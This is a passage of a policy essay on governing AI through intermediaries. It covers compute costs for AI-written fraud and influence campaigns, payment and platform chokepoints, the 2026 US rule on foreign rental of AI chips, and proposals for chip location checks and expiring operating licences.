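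The study's concession that compute limits can curb scale is most convincing for its examples of mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones, where more computing power directly increases the harm. A limit would have to be extremely low to curb written fraud. Suppose a gang uses the same 30-billion-parameter model to write 10,000 tokens to each of a million people, enough for a long correspondence. That would take 6×10^20 FLOP, or about 420 chip-hours, and cost roughly $2,300. Four victims who each lost $700 would more than cover it. Live video takes more computation, but the gang can still spend a great deal on chips before the fraud becomes unprofitable.

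### Following the money

Other resources are harder for a fraudster to replace. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues tried to identify them in *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of the businesses behind spam. At the time, spammers mainly advertised counterfeit drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. To make a sale, they needed working web addresses, servers to host the shop, a bank to process the customer's card and someone to supply the goods.

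The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010. They visited the sites and traced them to 45 sales programmes, each of which supplied many spammers with shops and products. They attempted 120 purchases, and the 76 that were authorised revealed the sellers' banks. These purchases led to only 13 banks, three of which handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

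Banks were also the hardest part of the business to replace. A spammer could register a new web address within minutes for a few dollars, but opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks would accept spammers. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that Western buyers' banks could refuse to pay the few banks that did.

Brand owners applied a version of this idea by making test purchases and complaining to Visa and MasterCard. Damon McCoy and colleagues found in *Priceless* (2012) that complaints often led banks to close the sellers' accounts, and that several programmes lost the ability to accept cards or went out of business. Brand owners had to keep up the pressure, because sellers looked for new banks and began to screen customers for investigators. Sellers of brands whose owners did not complain were largely left alone.

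This was good evidence for acting on payments, but spam customers were trying to buy something, usually with a card. Modern fraudsters can persuade victims to send cryptocurrency, which needs no merchant account. According to the FBI, complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 74% of AI-related losses in 2025. Banks can still intervene when a victim withdraws savings to buy cryptocurrency, and exchanges can block known scam addresses, but neither controls every step as the card networks did.

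### What banks, telecoms and platforms do now

When someone reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, the FBI can ask banks to freeze the money. In 2025 it tried this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. That is an impressive share of the money in those cases, but only about 3% of all reported losses.

A freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025, a Missouri homebuyer wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the account frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the problem and contacted the sending bank, which recalled the money. Neither the FBI nor the banks needed to know whether AI had written the fraudulent emails.

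Banks do more to prevent fraud when they have to bear the losses. American law has long limited cardholders' liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, which Anderljung and Hazell describe as an incentive for financial companies to invest in security. It offers much less protection to people tricked into making a transfer themselves. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud for domestic transfers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally.

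Early results in Britain were mixed. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, found that the number of these frauds fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while losses rose by 12%. Reimbursement helps victims, but these figures don't show that it has reduced total harm.

The FTC prioritizes action against American companies that unlawfully help foreign fraudsters, and says that focusing on access to payment systems and communication networks is particularly efficient. It alleged that Paddle, a British payment processor with an American subsidiary, had given technical-support scammers in Cyprus access to American customers' cards. Paddle, which was much easier for the FTC to reach than the scammers were, settled for $5 million in 2025.

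Telephone companies are another point of control. US rules require them to verify caller identification on the internet-based parts of their networks, which makes it harder to fake a number. The FTC has worked with other agencies and the industry to trace illegal calls to the companies that let them into the country. It sent warning letters to more than 30 of these companies and says this significantly disrupted overseas scams, though it gives no figures. Scammers can switch to other carriers or to messaging apps.

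Reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020 (FTC, *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher*, 2026). Platforms can remove fake accounts and refuse fraudulent advertisements, but they earn money from the advertisements they accept. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. If the estimate is even roughly right, voluntary action by platforms is unlikely to be enough.

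Some governments have therefore imposed duties on platforms too. Britain's Online Safety Act requires them to reduce users' exposure to fraud, and in February 2025 Australia passed a law that can require banks, telecoms and platforms to prevent and disrupt scams. Covering all three makes sense because a single fraud often passes through each of them. American efforts are more fragmented. *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, largely independently of one another.

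All these measures also burden honest people. A bank that delays suspicious transfers will delay some house purchases, and a platform will reject some genuine advertisers. But a bank can ask a customer about one unusual payment, while a chip seller would have to refuse a computer to someone who might use it for almost anything. Anderljung and Hazell consider restrictions on capabilities most justified where later measures are not effective enough. Measures against fraud are far from sufficient, but compute controls would add little to them because the fraud takes so little compute.

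### When there is no payment to stop

Influence campaigns are attempts to change what people believe or how they vote, often through accounts made to look like those of ordinary citizens. The harm is even more diffuse than the harm from fraud, because no individual voter can show a loss. Victims usually don't pay anything either, so banks are less useful.

*From Compute to Coercion* proposes duties for compute and cloud providers as one response. It argues that domestic law usually acts too late, and that international law is often hard to apply until an operation crosses a threshold, such as the use of force, and investigators can attribute it to a state. Providers could identify customers, preserve records, report certain high-risk activities and suspend access in defined cases. Their duties would depend on how severe the risk is and how much they know and control.

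Such records might help investigators trace an operation that rents a large amount of hardware, but they would be of little help against one the size of the Brexit campaign in *Small models, big threats*. Writing 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each with a 30-billion-parameter model would take 6×10^17 FLOP, or about 25 minutes on one H100. At the cloud price used earlier, this would cost less than $3.

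The original campaign also used about 13,000 accounts, which are much harder to obtain in bulk than text. Anderljung and Hazell point out that AI-written propaganda has little effect if nobody sees it. They mention identity checks or a small subscription fee as ways to make convincing accounts scarcer. A $1 fee per account would have cost the operators about $13,000, thousands of times as much as the computation. Platforms can also look for accounts that act together and limit how widely their posts spread.

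These measures have serious drawbacks. Identity checks could expose dissidents who need anonymity, and a state that runs an influence campaign can easily pay a small fee. Platforms may also mistake an organised but genuine political movement for a covert operation. The benefits are difficult to judge because the number of posts in a campaign is a poor measure of how many minds it changed. *Small models, big threats* describes the Brexit campaign as widely thought to have influenced the vote, which is much weaker than evidence that it did.

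Harm spread across many people is a reason to act through intermediaries, though not necessarily compute providers. The best intermediary is usually one that controls something the wrongdoer needs and cannot easily replace, such as access to an audience for influence campaigns or, often, a payment route for fraud. Restricting compute would work better only if the harm required so much of it that losing access to chips would stop the campaign.

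## Chinese companies renting AI chips abroad

Training a leading AI model takes enough compute that losing it would matter. Chinese developers cannot freely buy the best American-designed chips, so several rent chips in data centres outside China. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that remotely accessed and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

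On 19 November 2026, a US rule to restrict Chinese companies' rental of AI chips abroad took effect. The rule tests the condition about foreign actors, because American courts can reach the chips but not the developers.

### Why chips are easier to reach than developers

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model that might later help the Chinese military plan cyberattacks. An American prosecutor can do very little about it. The developer may have no staff or property in the US, and China has no extradition treaty with the US. There may also be nothing to prosecute, because training a powerful model in China is not in itself a crime under American law and nobody has been hurt yet. The American government is mostly worried about access risk.

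Nvidia, on the other hand, is an American company, and people who wilfully break US export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. The controls also still apply to a chip after its first sale. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, whoever makes or owns them. The new rule keeps this claim worldwide for advanced computing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A server maker in Taiwan and a data centre in Malaysia may therefore both need American permission to pass on the same chip.

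The data centre's operator may have no more property in America than the developer does. But it will want more chips in a year or two, and the US can stop it from getting them. This threat is weaker than prison, but it doesn't require a trial or the cooperation of a foreign court.

### Why renting stayed legal

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) updated those controls a year later, partly because Nvidia had designed slower chips that fell just outside them. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce. Policy towards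 China then loosened in some respects. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 set conditions for selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, including that shipments of each product not exceed half the number sold for use in the US. In June BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they take delivery.

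These rules all govern the movement of chips, but someone who rents a chip over the internet never receives it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the bureau concluded that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer that could not buy them itself.

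Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the US government chose this system for good reasons and that the Malaysian route was legal by design. The bureau now takes a stricter view. Morrison Foerster considers the new rule's claims about the legal status of some earlier rentals significant but contestable.

### What the new rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the movement of chips rather than declaring that renting one out is an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country on the bureau's D:5 list. That list covers countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The requirement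 applies wherever the data centre is located. Officials will decide licence applications case by case.

In export law, "knowing" something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. The rule also explicitly requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers carefully, including any direct or indirect ownership by people or companies from the listed places.

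Compute is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, officials multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

> TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,000 × 16 = 16,000
>
> chips at the threshold ≈ 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

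Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them reach the limit.

This is a low threshold by the standards of frontier training. At the effective speed used in earlier examples, 750 H100s would take more than 50 years to train Grok 4. In a year they could perform about 9.5×10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. That is still enough for useful work. According to its December 2024 technical report, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which 750 H100s could perform in roughly four months.

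The threshold is based on how many chips a customer can use, whatever the customer runs on them, so it applies to inference as well as training. This avoids one weakness of the training thresholds in the EU and California.

The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. This applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers, but not if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the transactions are reported. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them.

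The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to have advanced chips made in third countries. Without this restriction, a company that lost access to rented Nvidia chips might have had a foreign factory make chips of its own design.

### One data centre in Malaysia

Imagine a Malaysian company that plans to fill a new data centre in Johor with 4,000 H100s. It wants to rent 2,000 of them to a Singaporean company and the rest to Malaysian banks and hospitals.

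The supplier first needs a licence to ship any of the 4,000 chips, including those for the hospitals, because Malaysia is one of the five countries and the buyer is not American.

The data centre then has to find out who its customers are. The Singaporean company has an office, a local director and a local bank account, but its ultimate parent is an AI developer in Hangzhou, so the rule treats the company as a Chinese customer. Its 2,000 chips amount to 32 million TPP, well above the limit, so the supplier also needs a licence under the control on data centres.

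The answer changes with the details:

| Change to the example | Licence because of the destination? | Licence because of the Chinese customer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The customer rents only 700 chips, or 11.2 million TPP | Yes | No |
| The customer rents 700 chips at each of two linked data centres | Yes | Yes |
| A Malaysian reseller rents the 2,000 chips for the Hangzhou developer | Yes | Yes, because indirect access counts |
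| The customer only recommends products to online shoppers | Yes | No |
| An American company owns the data centre | No, if the transactions are reported | Yes |

Linked data centres are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A developer could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and run ten separate jobs. If it connected them for one large training run, officials might decide that the sites were linked. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies address both the threshold and how the rule adds up compute.

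Now suppose the customer starts with 500 chips and asks for another 500 a year later, when a bank gives up its space. The additional chips have already been in Malaysia for a year, so nobody needs to ship them. The data centre still needs a licence because the rule treats the new arrangement as a change in the chips' use.

A data centre that was already renting significant compute to a Chinese company when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, it will "face future export restrictions" if it continues without one. The bureau may struggle to fine a Malaysian company for a contract that looked legal when the company signed it, but it can refuse the company's next order of chips.

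### Checking the customer, because nobody can see the use

The rule targets users based on who they are because regulators cannot see what they are doing. The bureau worries that advanced AI could help foreign governments develop weapons, steal algorithms, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. But even a data centre operator who knows a customer well cannot normally tell a model for military logistics from one for delivery vans, and the same model might be used for both.

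Officials have the same difficulty inside China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says it is structurally very difficult to verify how buyers there intend to use chips, because owners can move the chips after import and the state deliberately mixes civilian and military technology.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed checking cloud customers before the rule existed, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banks' duty to establish who their clients are, known as KYC. Providers would keep records, verify customers who used enough compute to develop frontier models, and report high-risk cases to the government. Egan and Heim wanted officials to be able to adjust the threshold over time so that the scheme would not affect ordinary customers. They also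 saw an advantage in renting chips over selling them, because a cloud provider can limit a customer's compute or cut the customer off at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version of this. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and collect details such as their addresses, payment methods and IP addresses. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal was mainly meant to give the government information about foreign customers, and it did not cover a Malaysian company that owned its data centre and had no American partner.

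Later measures gave customer checks a different purpose. The January 2026 rule on sales to China requires buyers to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. After the bureau's guidance in June, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to trace each buyer's ultimate owners. The November rule extends these checks to data centres anywhere in the world. Above the threshold, a company that finds that a customer has a Chinese parent must get a licence or turn the customer away, rather than simply report it.

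Whether headquarters are a good test depends on which risk the government has in mind. Suppose 1,000 companies rent more than 750 chips each. Fifty are Chinese, and five of those do work that helps the Chinese military. A rule that stops all fifty Chinese companies stops all five of these but only 45 of the other 995 companies, or 4.5%. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, its targetedness ratio is about 22, assuming it affects each company it stops equally. Among Chinese companies alone, however, the ratio is 1, because the rule stops all of them, whether or not they help the military.

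If the risk is that China as a whole will gain a lead in AI, those 45 companies matter too, because their models, engineers and profits could all contribute to that lead, whatever they are working on today. In that case, where a company is headquartered and how many chips it rents are close to what the government wants to measure. They are still weak evidence that a particular company is helping to build weapons.

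The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, is an exception to this approach because it depends on how the chips are used. A Chinese shopping company could rent 2,000 chips for recommendations and secretly train a language model on some of them at night. The data centre's operator might notice a change in power use or network traffic if it were looking for one, but it has little commercial reason to look.

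### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

There is some direct evidence that export controls have constrained Chinese AI companies. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, found that using chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. It also found that Western hardware still generated most of DeepSeek's tokens. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The rental business is further evidence, since Chinese companies would have little reason to rent billions of dollars' worth of servers abroad if they could get equally good chips at home.

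According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies have adapted by processing many users' requests together and dividing the work of answering each request between different machines, so each chip does more. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the 2022 controls. V3's success embarrassed people who had expected those controls to keep China well behind. But Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the October 2023 update, so V3 is much stronger evidence of what good engineers can do with slightly worse chips than of what they could do with none.

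Neither side's evidence is strong. One delayed model does not show how fast DeepSeek would have moved with unlimited Nvidia chips, and a Chinese company may have political reasons to try Huawei's. Continued Chinese progress also does not show that controls are useless if China got nearly half of its AI compute by getting around them.

A rough calculation gives a sense of what is at stake. If China lost half its AI compute, and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would need t years to recover its previous level, where

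> 5^t = 2, so t ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

This estimate assumes that the new rule ends all remote access and that smuggling also stops, so it is too high for the rule alone. But it could be too low, because Chinese developers might otherwise have relied on foreign data centres for most of their future growth. A delay of a few months would be valuable to a government that believes a short lead could be decisive, but may not be worth much to one that expects a long competition.

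The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so it is too early to see any effect on Chinese models, but it has already disrupted business. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia has reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put related loans on hold. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes suppliers and investors pulling back from anything connected with China.

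SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training at home and running inference abroad. Open-weight models could make that easier. If a Malaysian company downloads a Chinese model and sells access to it as its own business, it is probably not supplying compute to a Chinese company.

### What it costs other people

Some of the people affected have nothing to do with Chinese AI. A Malaysian hospital group now needs an American licence to get its own chips, while an American company building nearby does not. The bureau justifies this difference by the risk that chips will be diverted, and an American parent company is easier to punish if chips go missing. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over their local competitors, and Southeast Asian governments may reasonably suspect that this was partly intended.

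Harmless Chinese users lose out too. A company in Shanghai that needs 1,000 chips to search for cancer drugs is treated like one that builds weapons, at least until someone reviews its licence application. The bureau can reply that it exempts recommender systems and anyone using fewer than about 750 H100s, and that it will consider each application separately. How much this helps depends on how quickly the bureau decides on applications and how often it approves them, and there is no record of either yet.

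Companies may also go further than the law requires. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* reports that one cloud provider has blocked internet traffic from every D:5 country and tightened identity checks for all its customers. The block would stop a student in Beijing who wanted two chips for an afternoon, but not a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore, which is the sort of customer the rule was written for. The identity checks might catch the subsidiary.

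Nvidia's main complaint about export controls has been lost sales. In August 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described China as a $50 billion opportunity (Fortune, 2025). Supporters of the controls think the lost sales are justified. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". An economic reply is that, while chips are scarce, another customer will usually take a chip that a Chinese company cannot rent, so Nvidia loses less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. That reply will be weaker if supply catches up with demand.

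Huang's argument about the longer-term effects is better. In an interview reported by Wccftech, he predicted that China would respond to a ban by creating its own ecosystem of chips and software, and that Nvidia might become irrelevant there. Ball makes a similar point about controls in general. Beijing was trying to build a chip industry long before 2022 and would continue even if the US sold it everything, which is the usual reply to this argument. But DeepSeek and Alibaba don't have to share Beijing's priorities. As long as they can rent Nvidia chips in Johor, they have a reason to keep writing software for them. If they lose that access, Huawei gains customers with money and skilled engineers who can help improve its products.

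The November rule differs here from Egan and Heim's proposal, which would let many foreign customers keep renting under supervision, so that the US could see what they were using and cut them off in a crisis. The US can no longer cut off a developer that has moved to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. The licensing system could still work much like their scheme if the bureau approved rentals on condition that the data centre kept records and limited each customer's compute. If the bureau refuses nearly all applications, the US will delay Chinese developers now but lose influence over them later.

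China can also retaliate. It has previously cut off exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had to resume some sales to China to restart those exports. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, favour some restrictions but think that badly designed ones damage American interests, and that politicians are not thinking through the consequences. They expect more legislation anyway. The House has already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give officials explicit power to regulate remote access directly rather than through the movement of chips.

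### Shell companies and a small agency

A check on headquarters works only if the data centre can find the real headquarters. A Chinese developer can set up a company in Singapore, or pay an independent one to rent chips for it. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that shell companies can hide who benefits from a sale.

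The rule addresses this by covering indirect access and requiring companies to investigate ownership. Large rentals are also hard to disguise completely. A new company with three employees that wants 5,000 chips and pays a year in advance should raise suspicion. But the data centre's operator earns money from the contract and may prefer not to investigate. In Kraakman's terms, the operator is a gatekeeper with too little incentive to act. The threat of losing future chips has to supply that incentive, and it is credible only if violations are likely to be discovered.

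The Bureau of Industry and Security is small for this job. In 2024 it had only about a dozen officers abroad to check on goods of every kind, from machine tools to aircraft parts. It now also has to review licences for five more countries, read the reports on American buyers and watch data centres around the world. The bureau did not write the rule, which its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen that before.

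The US hopes that others will do much of the enforcement. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, and Malaysia is preparing advice for its data centres about companies that the US has blacklisted. Malaysian officials can visit a data centre in Johor and demand its customer records far more easily than American officials can. But they also have an industry to protect, and may not be eager to find violations. Even an honest operator with perfect records can identify only the people who use the chips in its own building, so it can't help with chips that were diverted on the way there.

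## Smuggled chips, and chips that check their location or licence

Once a smuggled chip is running in China, American officials cannot seize it or visit the building where it is kept, and its owner has no reason to answer their questions. Prosecutors may convict the seller, but that does not recover the chip. Engineers have therefore proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or around a chip that report on its use or limit it. One would show roughly where a chip is. Another would stop a chip from working unless its owner kept renewing a licence.

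### How many chips reach China

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so they had to rely on indirect evidence such as journalists' reports. Grunewald's more recent estimate for China does not separate smuggled chips from rented ones.

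Criminal cases provide a rough check, and the table shows three of the largest. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes the Californian case. Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026) gives the total for the Super Micro case, and AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) covers its latest charges.

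| Defendants | Value of the hardware | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Texas businessman and his company | At least $160 million | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| People linked to the server maker Super Micro, first charged in March 2026 | About $2.5 billion in sales; at least $510 million allegedly reached China within a few weeks in spring 2025 | One defendant awaiting trial; prosecutors had just charged a Chinese businessman as well |
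| The owner of a Californian technology company | More than $300 million | Arrested on 1 October 2026 on a three-count indictment |

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts eleven people charged and two guilty pleas in cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. The $974 million total appears to include only $510 million from the Super Micro case.

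If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, then 10,000 chips cost $375 million and 140,000 cost $5.25 billion. The prosecutions don't cover the same period as the 2024 estimate, and most of the allegations are unproven. Still, the cases suggest that the bottom of the range is too low and, if the median is about right, that prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade.

### Timing a reply

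A location check uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It has three steps:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance. The time then sets a limit on the distance:

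> greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within

> 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, which gives a limit of 1,500 km. A cautious official would use this larger figure, because the signal might have travelled partly by radio, which is faster than fibre. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

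In the Johor example, the trusted server could be across the strait in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, and one that replies within 1 millisecond is no more than 150 km from the server.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in China or the network in Johor may be busy. Officials could therefore use the check to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but not to prove that it was smuggled. They would have to follow up on chips that repeatedly replied late or not at all, some of which would be broken or switched off. Following up on these chips would still be a better use of a dozen export officers than visiting data centres at random.

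The method also has limits that better timing would not remove. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building. The server also locates the key rather than the chip, so the result is only as reliable as the chip's ability to keep its key secret. Finally, the chips in Johor will pass every check even if a developer in Hangzhou rents them over the internet. Location checks therefore address smuggling but not remote rental, which still requires someone to identify the customer.

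### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that does some of this, called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as an optional tool to help customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US would have to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

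According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software assesses location from communication delays and data about the servers. It runs on machines the customer controls, and a smuggler's customer has no reason to install it. Its coverage of 100,000 chips is also small, below the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone. It mainly makes it harder for a cloud company that wants more chips from Nvidia to lose track of those it already has.

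Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on the bill within days, but it is not yet law.

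The Act might not lead to location checks at all. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count as one (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, and that "periodic" does not guarantee this. An automatic location check would have an advantage here, because a server can run it several times a day without warning.

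In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but about two weeks later it decided to require its own location software, which makes Foster's account more plausible, at least for the less demanding forms of tracking.

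### Licences that expire

Location checks are a form of verification, so they depend on the threat of a penalty. Aarne and Petrie expect that threat to work least on the actors most likely to misuse AI. A Malaysian cloud company will respond to the server's location check because it wants to buy next year's chips, but a Chinese military laboratory with smuggled chips will not, and the US will learn only that some chips are missing.

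An operating licence is a form of enforcement, because it acts on the chip whether or not anyone can find or punish the owner. Researchers call the usual design offline licensing, since the chip does not need an internet connection. It could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds in the public half of a cryptographic key, a random number generator and a counter that the owner cannot reset.
2. The chip produces a new random number, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority.
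3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that contains this number and an allowance of computation.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds the allowance to its counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner gets another licence.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence or copying one from another chip. The authority could make each renewal depend on a location check, an inspection or evidence about the chip's users. Failing the location check would then have consequences even for an owner who ignores fines.

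Suppose each licence allows 30 days of work. At the effective speed in earlier examples, an H100 would have an allowance of about

> (4×10^14) × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10^21 FLOP

If smugglers obtained 750 such chips just after renewal, the buyer could perform about 7.8×10^23 FLOP before the chips all stopped working, roughly a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Each chip would lose about 98% of a four-year working life, so few buyers would pay much for one.

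This changes the deterrence inequality in a different way from a location check. Better tracking raises the chance that a smuggler will face a penalty. A licence reduces what the smuggler can gain, which matters more when most of the people involved are abroad. The two mechanisms would affect the holders of a chip quite differently:

| Who holds the chip | Location check | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
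| Cloud company that wants more chips | Answers, to protect its future orders | Renews on time |
| Reseller planning to divert the chip | Faces a greater risk of discovery | Has little to sell, because the chip will soon stop |
| Foreign military laboratory | Ignores the check | Loses the chip's use, unless it can defeat the lock |

Shorter licences would give a smuggler's customer less time to use the chips, but they would also make honest owners more dependent on the authority. If a hospital's chips need a new licence every day, a fault in the licensing system on Monday could stop its work on Tuesday. If licences lasted 30 days and were renewed after 20, the authority would have ten days to repair the fault.

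### What exists and what engineers still have to build

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies 20 hardware-level mechanisms by function and readiness. It rates the readiness of each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are currently deployable because they already exist. Metering computation on the chip, which the licence described above depends on, requires research and development because no working prototype suitable for governance exists. The paper also places hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms.

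It compares three ways to build a meter:

- Petrie has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks licences and can switch off essential circuits. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Having so many blocks provides redundancy, but they lie exposed across the chip rather than inside one protective case.
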